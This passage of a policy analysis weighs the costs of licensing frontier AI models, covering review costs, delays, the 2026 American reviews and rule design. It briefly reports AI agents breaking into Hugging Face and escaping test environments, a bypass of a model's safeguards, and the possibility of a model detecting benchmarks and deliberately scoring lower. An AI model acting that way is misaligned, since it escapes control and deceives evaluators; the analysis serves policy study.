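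The paperwork costs even less, according to the few official estimates. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report every quarter on their training, tests and security, under an executive order that President Trump later rescinded. It estimated that this would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about $1m at an assumed $200 an hour. The department had some reason to keep that estimate low, because it was proposing the rule. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with its AI rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. It made that estimate before lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models, so the figures are a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google spends.

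The worked example in the earlier sections included $20m for fees, staff and computing power. Judging by the published figures, this is probably more than a developer would need, even with human comparison groups and paperwork included.

| Part of the review | Published figure | Generous allowance per model |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs | $5m |
| Skilled staff | Thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards | $7.5m (30 people for three months, at $1m a year each) |
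| Human comparison groups | More than 1,500 hours for METR's tasks | $3m |
| Secure access and outside evaluators | $300,000–$600,000 for the lowest level of audit | $3.5m |
| Paperwork | 5,000 hours a year for all developers together | $1m |
| Total | | $20m |

OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3bn in the first half of 2025 and spent about $6.7bn on research and development, according to figures obtained by The Information. At that rate of spending, four reviews a year at $20m each would have cost about 0.6% of its research and development spending. OpenAI has grown considerably since then.

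The same reviews would be a serious burden for a smaller company. A developer with $500m in revenue, the level below which California and New York exempt developers from their frontier laws, would spend 4% of it on a single review. Small developers may also know less about what to prepare for. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the American government's unpublished rules for reviewing frontier models, while open-source developers were largely left out.

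OpenAI has asked for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by the Commerce Department's centre, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI presumably expects to be able to afford the tests. The Decoder also points out that compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies, so OpenAI's support is not good evidence that the burden would be light for everyone.

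### What a month's wait costs

The cost of delay depends on how fast a new model loses its lead. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median model to top Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, stayed there for about seven weeks. A 30-day wait equals about 60% of that time. Ball argues in his Hyperdimensional essay that every week of delay hurts developers because they recover a large part of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink.

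A 30-day wait can shorten a developer's lead by less than 30 days. Suppose its model is ready on 1 March and a rival will have a better one ready on 19 April, 49 days later. If only the first developer has to wait, its model leads for 19 days instead of 49. If the rival has to wait too, the first model still leads for 49 days, from 31 March to 19 May. And if officials test the model during the last month of the developer's own preparations, the tests may not delay the release at all.

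A single body that treated all developers alike would therefore reduce any developer's lead only slightly, but the public would always be using models about a month older than it could have had. Developers whose closest rivals were abroad and did not need the body's consent would have the most to lose.

In the worked example, releasing an untested model was worth $3.9bn over a year, or about $10.7m a day. The first test was worth $555m and cost $20m to run, so it is worth requiring only if it delays release by less than about 50 days. The table applies this calculation to four waiting periods that people in Washington have proposed or adopted.

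| Wait | Where it comes from | Share of a seven-week lead | Cost of delay in the example | Net value of the first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Some in the industry asked for this | 29% | $150m | $385m |
| 30 days | Executive order of June 2026 (upper limit) | 61% | $321m | $214m |
| 60 days | American AI Security Act, with its extension | 122% | $641m | –$106m |
| 90 days | Draft of the order, May 2026 (upper limit) | 184% | $962m | –$427m |

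The example is invented, so its break-even point of 50 days can't be relied on for real models. If a dangerous model would do $200bn of harm instead of $50bn, the first test is worth almost $3bn and even a 90-day wait is worthwhile. But for any given estimate of the harm, the length of the wait matters far more than the evaluator's bill, because two extra days cost about as much as the entire $20m allowance.

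### Why lost revenue overstates the loss

The $10.7m a day is the loss to society as a whole. A developer that complains about delay is more likely to quote its own lost revenue, which usually overstates that loss.

Suppose a new model would bring in $100m a week. If it is late, its customers spend $50m of that on the developer's older models and $30m on a rival's, and keep the other $20m. The developer loses $50m of revenue, but $30m of that goes to the rival. Earning the remaining $20m would have taken $8m of computing power, which is now free for other work, so the companies together are $12m a week worse off. Their customers also lose, because they have to use a worse model or none. If the new model would have been worth $25m a week to them beyond what they paid for it, the total loss is $37m a week, about three-quarters of the revenue the developer lost.

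In this example, lost revenue would understate the cost only if the model's value to customers beyond its price, plus its value to people who never paid for it, exceeded $38m a week. A model that sped up the search for new medicines could be worth that much.

A developer can still use a model internally while waiting to release it publicly, for instance to write software for the next one. Part of the wait may also benefit others, because under the June order selected "trusted partners" would get early access to a covered model to help secure critical infrastructure, ideally before criminals could use the model to look for weaknesses in that infrastructure.

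Ball mentions two further harms that don't appear in a developer's sales figures. Developers need large numbers of real users to learn where a model's safeguards are too strict or too loose, so a long wait can slow safety work. He also points out that investors are building data centres on the assumption of a worldwide market. If the government let only a hundred or so companies use each new model, there might be far too many data centres, and he thinks a market panic is possible. This second harm would come from keeping models off the general market indefinitely, since a 30-day wait would do little to the return on a data centre that runs for years.

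### The American reviews of 2026

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the American government came close to acting as a single licensing body. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model apparently able to find security flaws in much of the world's software, and had given access only to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks. Officials began to plan an order on testing, but President Trump called off the signing on 21 May. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*.

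Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that was nearly identical to the earlier draft, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identifies two notable changes. The government's access to a model before release fell from a maximum of 90 days to 30, after some in the industry had pushed for 14, and the Commerce Secretary was added to the officials to consult.

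The text in the Federal Register gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. Officials would share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. However, the 30 days come before a developer releases the model to its trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long those partners may have it before everyone else. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days even if every agency kept to the timetable.

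Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, as Fortune (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. It complained that officials had not detailed their concern in their letter.

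The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. It says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming.

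On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. Fable had been unavailable for 19 days, about 39% of the median time a model spends at the top of Epoch's index.

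Before that dispute was over, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), published on 25 June. Axios described this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June, OpenAI launched a limited preview, which went to about 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

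These 19 and 12 days are not directly comparable because Anthropic had to withdraw a product customers were already using, which is more disruptive than launching one late. But its other models stayed available throughout, so many customers could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor. Anthropic's lost sales would therefore overstate what its customers lost.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Officials had also circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, but that effort stalled (The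 Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring writes that with this accord the White House appears to be moving away from government scrutiny and towards light regulation, which the president called "self-policing".

### Too many tests, or no pass mark

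Critics from different political camps call the summer's events de facto licensing, though for different reasons. Ball mainly objects that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a developer had to do to get it. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks of its preview without publishing a safety standard, so Ball was too pessimistic in predicting that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had one. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have known beforehand what would satisfy the officials.

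The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worries most about the president's power over which models are released. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), it argues that a president could secretly clear one company's model and hold back its competitor's, perhaps because he or his family had invested in one of the companies. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

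Londoño, of the Cato Institute, told reporters in June that the order was imperfect but "a step in the right direction". By July he thought the system might be worse than an FDA for AI. He dislikes the FDA's approach too, but says a formal agency at least has to give public reasons, tie its decisions to specific risks and hear appeals.

The administration rejects the comparison with licensing. The White House said in June that it was not overseeing all new models, because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". David Sacks, an adviser to the president on AI, said the order was meant only for models with a marked jump in cyber abilities. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, he called the shorter window "a game changer" that would let developers take part without delaying their releases. Fortune (2026) noted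 that OpenAI also described its limited launch as voluntary. It is hard to know how much weight that description deserves, because OpenAI agreed to the request while a government order still kept Anthropic's newest models off the market.

Neither case looks like over-testing in the sense of a long list of useless tests. The classified benchmarks were not due until August. Testers, including some from the government, had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards when officials withdrew it because of a single outside report. Officials had no rule for deciding which findings were serious enough to justify withdrawing a model.

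Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no developer could release a new frontier model. It suspects no company can yet build safeguards that nobody can bypass. If that is right, a test that fails any model with a known bypass will fail dangerous and safe models alike, and so has no value.

A missing pass mark can also lead to over-testing later. Developers who don't know which result will satisfy officials may run every test they can think of, and officials who haven't committed to a standard can always ask for another. But the two problems need different remedies, since a published standard might have helped Anthropic in June and a limit on the number of tests would not have.

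Cybersecurity should be one of the easier subjects for a standard, but the dispute over Fable suggests that it is harder than checking whether a model can exploit a flaw. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a model either exploits a given flaw or it doesn't, which is much simpler to judge than whether it could help someone build a bioweapon. On this view, the order's main fault is that the reviews are voluntary, so a reckless developer can decline to take part. In the Fable dispute, people accepted that the model could find the flaws in Amazon's report but disagreed over whether it mattered that somebody had got past the safeguards to do something weaker models could also do.

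Anthropic is drafting a scale for such cases with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

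If Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct, Amazon's finding would score low on the first question. Officials could use a shared scale of this kind to decide when to act, and developers could use it to see what they need to fix. The government would also be judging the companies by a standard they had written themselves.

Most of the technical detail on the Fable dispute comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the finding was minor. That includes its statement that researchers at the Commerce Department's centre agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't rule out that officials had better reasons than Anthropic knew of.

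### Signs of too little testing

Outside the disputes over Fable and GPT-5.6, there is more evidence of hurried testing than of excessive testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to evaluate new models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Even with faster methods, a 30-day review will miss a danger that takes two months to find. Apollo Research and the British institute had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

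The American government is also short of people who could do the work. Ball writes that the staff of the Commerce Department's centre were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring and could not communicate with other agencies. He knew of nobody in the administration with experience in frontier AI. The centre's $10m a year would pay for half of one review at the generous allowance of $20m. Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power would ease the shortage, but the government would then depend on Anthropic for help in judging Anthropic's models.

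An understaffed licensing body might impose a long delay. If five people have to review four models, most of the wait is time in a queue, during which nobody learns anything about the models. The developer loses as much from a day in the queue as from a day of thorough review. Hiring more evaluators could therefore both reduce the compliance burden and improve the testing, while only shortening the list of tests might not do both.

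During the summer, developers also disclosed several cases in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The best known was at Hugging Face in July. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The commission's chairman has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win regulations that keep out competitors.

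The incidents are clearer evidence of poor control over AI agents than of too few tests before release. OpenAI was testing the agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so a licence required only for public release would not have stopped them. Longer testing could have increased the risk if the test environment was insecure.

They do suggest that the June order covers too narrow a danger. Its benchmarks measure a model's cyber abilities, but the summer's incidents also raised the question of what agents do when nobody has authorised an attack. A body that spent 30 days on a fifth test of cyber skill and none on how agents behave would be testing the first too much and the second too little. The total number of tests, or the money spent on them, would not reveal this problem.

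According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed the September accord promised on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, including checks that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and the companies will hire the auditors themselves, as Gujarat's industrial plants did under the system that produced many false reports.

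## How the rules of a licence set the number and cost of tests

A law that creates a licensing body also sets what the body may test for, who pays, how long a review may take and what happens if it runs late. Each of these rules changes what an official gains or risks by asking for another test, and a rule that discourages useless tests can also discourage useful ones.

Four American proposals from 2026 take different approaches. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and the government oversees. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would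 license independent verification organisations. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which went to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Anthropic has since shared its own draft bill with members of Congress.

### A closed list of risks or an open mandate

A closed list names the only risks the body may test for. It reduces over-testing that comes from fear of blame, because people can hardly blame an official for skipping a test that the law doesn't let her require. It also stops a body that wants to grow from expanding its testing to risks outside the list.

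American environmental law shows how a broad mandate can lengthen assessments. The National Environmental Policy Act requires an environmental impact statement for any major federal action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an official estimate from 2014 that the average statement took 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years. Courts can reject a statement that leaves out an important effect, so agencies have a reason to cover everything an opponent might raise. But some of that time is spent changing the projects themselves, so the broad mandate doesn't explain all of it.

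The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk by its size (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1bn of damage, in one incident) and a short list of causes. The definition excludes information that people can find in much the same form without a foundation model. This would stop a verifier from marking a model down for repeating information already on Wikipedia, the problem that Guha and colleagues found in early claims about pandemics.

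A closed list of risks may omit the next serious harm because nobody foresaw it. A list confined to weapons would not have covered the agents that escaped their test environments in 2026. A law could let the body study any risk at its own expense, but require it to publish a rule and hear objections before adding a risk to the release tests.

### Which developers and which models

A body that sets its own threshold can lower it to cover more models and justify a larger budget. The FRONTIER Act prevents this by allowing the official in charge to raise the threshold but not lower it. The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the official must review this threshold at least every two years.

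But dangerous models may also fall below the line. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding, but its training almost certainly used far less than 10²⁶ operations. It did well partly because it used more computing power on each answer, which a threshold based on training does not count. Hassabis would instead define frontier models by their scores on benchmarks. That would track ability more closely, but the standards body he proposes would choose the benchmarks and so decide how many models it tested.

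Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that anyone can measure training computation cleanly. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed training run, or have a model discover a more efficient design for its successor. The law would have to specify which of these computations count. Developers would have reasons to count in whatever way kept their models just under the threshold, and regulators might then audit training records to catch them, which would add to the compliance burden without making any model safer.

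Ball and Ramakrishnan would license or supervise the developer instead, which they call entity-based regulation. The law would apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing, and would cover how they manage risk across all their work, including security and models used only internally. The United States already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, and would keep some rules about particular models.

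Whether a licence covers each model or the whole company affects the number of reviews more than the length of each one. Suppose a developer releases or substantially changes six models a year. If each model needs its own licence and each review costs $20m, the developer pays $120m a year, and officials have six chances to delay a product. Two inspections of the whole company at $20m each would cost $40m without delaying any product. Officials would also no longer have to decide whether each change had produced a new model.

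A company with good procedures can still build a dangerous model, and an inspector who checks the procedures may not notice. Spending thresholds can leave gaps too. The FRONTIER Act requires outside verification only from developers that, over three years, have both had more than $5bn in revenue and spent at least $10bn on AI. A laboratory that spent $20bn on research and sold nothing would escape that duty, though the government could still use emergency powers against it. Anthropic's framework closes this gap by covering developers that exceed either $500m a year in AI revenue or $1bn a year in AI research spending. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested a revenue threshold of about $100m.

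### Fees, levies and taxes

How a body gets its money affects whether it gains from longer reviews. Hourly fees, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges for reactors, can reward slow work, though Congress limits how much the Commission gains from them. With a flat fee per review, the body gains nothing from extra hours but has a reason to hurry and to review more models. Tax funding removes these incentives but lets legislators underfund the body, as they arguably have with the Commerce Department's testing centre. A fixed levy on the industry is steadier, although the companies that pay it may expect some influence in return.

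None of these arrangements deals with tests that the body orders and the developer runs. In the invented example of the bureau, the official who ignored developers' costs would order the efficient 20 tests instead of 45 if the body had to reimburse the developer from a budget large enough to cover every worthwhile test. With a smaller budget, the body would skip some tests that were worth their cost. A law could instead require developers to pay for the first few tests and the body to pay for the rest.

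### Deadlines and the drug-review fee law of 1992

By the early 1990s, drug companies often waited more than two years for the FDA to approve a new drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, they agreed to pay fees, and the FDA agreed to hire more reviewers and to act on most standard applications within 12 months (later 10) and on priority ones within six, though acting could mean refusing an application or asking for more evidence. The application fee was flat, and by 2025 it was about $4.3m for a drug with clinical data. The law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, so the FDA would risk losing this income if it missed its targets.

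The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Approval times had begun to fall before the law, and the FDA gained staff and deadlines at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the deadlines contributed. The law reduced the wait after trials, which is the part of the burden that matters most for frontier models, but it did not reduce the number of trials that companies had to run.

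Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approval was worth $14bn to $31bn, with $7bn to $11bn going to producers and the rest to consumers. They also estimated that it saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies had submitted under the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Even on extreme assumptions, these drugs caused the loss of no more than about 56,000 years of life. That figure excludes harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

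The deadlines may still have caused some bad approvals. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals clustered in the weeks before a deadline. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before the deadline as for other drugs. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected them. Carpenter and his co-authors revised the data and stood by their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, this time counting warnings and alerts as well as withdrawals.

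Reviewers may have left the hardest cases until last, and those drugs might have caused more problems no matter when the FDA approved them. Even if the deadlines did cause the extra problems, Philipson and colleagues could be right that patients gained overall, because a deadline can get many good drugs to patients sooner while making each last-minute decision riskier. That conclusion would not carry over to frontier models if one mistaken approval could do as much harm as a generation of faulty drugs.

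The effect of a deadline also depends on what happens when the body misses it. A drug application stays with the FDA if the review runs late, but the American AI Security Act would let the developer release its model. From 1938 to 1962, a drug could likewise go on sale in the United States if the FDA had not objected within 60 days, extendable to 180. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market partly by declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. An AI body could do the same with a developer's test results, so automatic release would not necessarily stop it asking for more tests.

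Automatic release also rewards a developer for answering questions slowly. In the worked example, releasing a model before the first test is finished costs an average of $555m, about as much as a seven-week delay. A law could apply automatic release only to models that the developer can switch off, and require a model's weights to stay private until the body decides.

### Who has to prove what

If a developer has to show that its model is safe, as a drug company has to show that its drug is safe and effective, the standard of proof largely determines how many tests the developer needs. The model in the worked example starts with a 2% chance of being dangerous, and each independent pass cuts the odds of danger by nearly 80%. Showing that the chance is below 1% takes one pass, below 0.1% takes two, and below 0.01% takes four. An official who tightens the standard to protect herself from blame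 may therefore double the number of tests needed, even if the published list of tests stays the same.

If the body bears the burden of proof, doubt counts in favour of release. This gives the body less reason to ask for more tests, but it can also prevent justified refusals. Suppose the body has to show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. After one failed test, the probability of danger is 25%, which is too low to meet that standard but well above the 9.1% at which holding the model back becomes the better choice. The body would have to allow the release unless there was time for a second test. A second failure would raise the probability to 84%.

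The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and at a hearing the department must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, which is an easier standard to meet than "more likely than not". But the developer has most of the evidence, so a body that carries the burden of proof needs a right to see the developer's tests, including those that had unfavourable results.

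### Reusing results

A body that accepts old test results for a similar model avoids paying twice for the same information. The United States does this for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to earlier ones. The weakness is that small differences between successive devices can add up until the last differs greatly from the first. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced a metal hip implant that its manufacturer recalled in 2010 through a family tree of 95 earlier devices.

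The same drift could occur with AI. If the rules allowed each new model to be 10% more likely to be dangerous than the last, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as likely to be dangerous as the original. Comparing every new model with the last fully tested one would prevent this.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer can do less testing, and can skip the outside evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must generally have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on quick benchmarks of dangerous abilities, and must not create new ways to cause serious harm. METR (2025) includes a heading for such models in its template for developers' safety frameworks. This exemption should help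 most with minor updates and smaller versions of existing models. It offers little relief for a model that is more capable than any before it, and it could fail if a model detected the quick benchmarks and deliberately scored lower on them.

Governments can also accept each other's results. The European Union and the United States rely on each other's inspections of factories that make medicines for people, but each still decides which drugs to approve. They phased this in over about two years, as each checked the other's inspectors. A similar agreement on AI tests would spare developers duplicate work and still let each side refuse a licence. But if one side's tests were poor, the other would miss the same problems.

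### Separating the people who write, run and judge the tests

An evaluator who earns more from a longer list of tests should not write the list. Having someone else write it removes the conflict of interest, but the task can then fall to officials who know less than the evaluators.

The FRONTIER Act would keep most of the expertise with the verifiers. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Commerce Department would license it only after finding every element of its plan adequate. Fathom praises the bill for not requiring one testing method by law.

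A verifier's incentives under the bill are less clear. The developer would choose and hire it, which favours leniency. But if a model it had verified turns out to be inadequately safe, the department must revoke the verifier's licence unless the verifier shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer was at fault for not acting. A verifier could therefore protect itself by recommending every precaution it can think of. It has less reason to fear lawsuits, because the bill protects verifiers from suits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

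Anthropic's framework would separate the evaluators from the agency that acts on their findings. One suggested safeguard would let the agency act only on certain violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment of the model's risk. An official who disliked a good result could not then demand another test. However, giving the evaluator too little time or access is also a violation, so a careful developer would agree to almost anything the evaluator asked for to avoid that accusation.

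The framework also suggests that agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator. But if the agencies mistook a large number of tests for rigour, evaluators would have a reason to add more.

### Appeals and the removal of old tests

On appeal, officials must defend a test to someone who did not order it, which should discourage tests they cannot justify. Appeals work poorly if developers would rather run the test than risk losing the officials' goodwill, which Carpenter and Ezell describe. Appeals can also increase testing, since an official who expects to defend her decisions in court has a reason to collect more evidence first. An official who fears a lawsuit from a rich developer may also drop a test she should require.

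Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has ten days to request a hearing on an emergency order, and the department must decide within 30 days of the request. A federal court in Washington can then review a final order. The bill has no comparable procedure for extra assessments, which the department may demand "at any time" to check a finding, follow up a correction or monitor a change in risk. A developer that thought such a demand excessive would have to challenge it under general administrative law.

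Old tests need a different remedy because officials gain little by removing them. American law required animal tests of new drugs from 1938 until Congress removed the requirement in December 2022. Amodei warns that drug regulators could keep requiring tests long after AI simulations can replace them. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept a simulation.

A law could make every AI test expire after a year unless the body published a reason to keep it. Canada has used a similar idea for paperwork since 2012 and put it into law in 2015. When a new regulation adds to the administrative burden on business, officials must make an equal cut elsewhere. Hassabis would have his standards body replace outdated benchmarks, perhaps every quarter. This would keep the tests current, but the list would not get shorter if every dropped benchmark were replaced.

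Expiry could remove a useful test, because a test for a rare catastrophe may find nothing for years and look useless. Reviewers should therefore check whether a bad result would change the decision, and whether the test can still detect a model that evaluators have deliberately made dangerous.

### Rules that wait for cheaper compliance

AI may reduce the burden of complying with AI rules. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, expect AI systems to run evaluations, write reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. They propose an "automatability trigger", under which a legislature passes a rule now that takes effect only once AI tools can do most of the compliance work cheaply. For example, a duty to file a safety report might begin when software could prepare one for less than $10,000. Small companies would gain most, since they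 find compliance hardest to afford.

Automation lowers the cost of a test but does not change an official's reasons for ordering it. In the invented bureau example, halving the full cost of testing would raise the efficient number of tests from 20 to 32, but the official who ignores developers' costs would still order 45. The loss from her excess tests would fall from about $938,000 to $211,000, because each excess test would waste less. If automation also halved the $10,000 that each test costs the body, she would order 47 or 48.

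Some compliance costs would remain after automation. Software can't shorten a trial that measures whether novices learn laboratory skills, and it can't get an engineer a security clearance. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that regulation may stay costly, and they expect larger remaining costs than does the law professor Paul Ohm, who has argued that most regulation will soon impose no compliance burden.

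The trigger could also delay a rule for too long. The models capable of doing the compliance work might be the first ones dangerous enough to need it. Somebody would have to decide when the tools were good enough, and developers who wanted to postpone the rule could argue that the tools were not ready. An AI evaluator might also share the blind spots of the model it was testing, especially if the same company had trained both.

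### Rules that only compliant developers would accept

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask whether a regulator can offer terms that attract developers who comply with its requirement and drive away those who do not. In their model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses from a menu of licences. Each licence limits what the developer can earn, depending on how its system performs in a test. The menu works if it meets two conditions:

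- For a non-compliant developer, E[π(z)] ≤ C for every licence on the menu.
- For a compliant developer, E[π(z)] > C for at least one licence.

C is the entry fee, z is the test result, π(z) is the most the developer can earn after that result, and E is the average over possible results.

The test from the worked example shows how a fee could replace further testing. Dangerous models pass it 20% of the time and safe ones 95% of the time. Suppose the fee is $1bn, and a developer can earn up to $4bn if its model passes and nothing if it fails. The developer of a dangerous model can expect to earn at most $0.8bn, less than the fee, so it does not apply. The developer of a safe model can expect up to $3.8bn, so it does. One imperfect test is enough because the fee deters developers of dangerous models from applying. But the fee has to be at least a fifth of what a successful model can earn. A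 model worth $20bn would need a fee of $4bn, which few companies could risk.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex, known as a credal set. The set is closed if it includes its boundary, and convex if any random mixture of two non-compliant systems is also non-compliant.

A checklist of separate tests often breaks this condition. Suppose a system fails if at least 1% of its answers help with cyberattacks or at least 1% help with biological weapons. Model A gives harmful cyber answers 1.5% of the time and no harmful biological ones, while model B does the reverse, so both fail. A developer could pass both tests without improving either model by sending each request to one of the two at random, because the combined system would give each kind of harmful answer only 0.75% of the time.

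If the regulator sets the terms strictly enough to make this trick unprofitable, it also shuts out an honest developer whose single model gives each kind of answer 0.75% of the time. A combined limit of 1% on the two kinds would avoid this, because the mixture would then fail as well. A regulator can thus shut out compliant developers even if every test on its list is sound.

The result has limited use for frontier licensing so far. It assumes that developers know whether they comply, but a developer may believe that a dangerous model is safe. The paper's experiments concern fairness and misleading patterns in data, not catastrophes. A combined limit also makes sense only if the harms are comparable, and a regulator might reasonably refuse to trade a biological risk against a cyber one.

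### The four proposals compared

The proposals divide the work very differently. Anthropic's draft bill is early and private, so the table takes the bill's terms from Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and from the June framework that Anthropic based it on.

| Proposal | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Who pays | Time limit | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
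| Amodei's aviation-style regulator | Evaluators, under standards set by the government | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | Left open | None given | The government, for four listed risks |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Mostly the industry | Up to 30 days before release, in the voluntary phase | Nobody at first; later a model must pass the body's tests |
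| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, with the Commerce Department's approval | The verifiers | The developer | No wait before release; reports at least every six months | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Mainly the developer, with outside evaluators checking its work | The developer and registered evaluators | The developer or a common fund, under the June framework | 72 hours for evaluators to report an imminent risk | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

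The regulator Amodei proposes would tend to require too much testing. Tests would be compulsory before release, the government could block a release, and it would have no deadline for deciding. The main restraints are the closed list of four risks and his call for safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. According to Axios, he wants the government to have the power to block releases from the first day. His company is more cautious and suggests in its framework that policymakers could start with a lighter approach.

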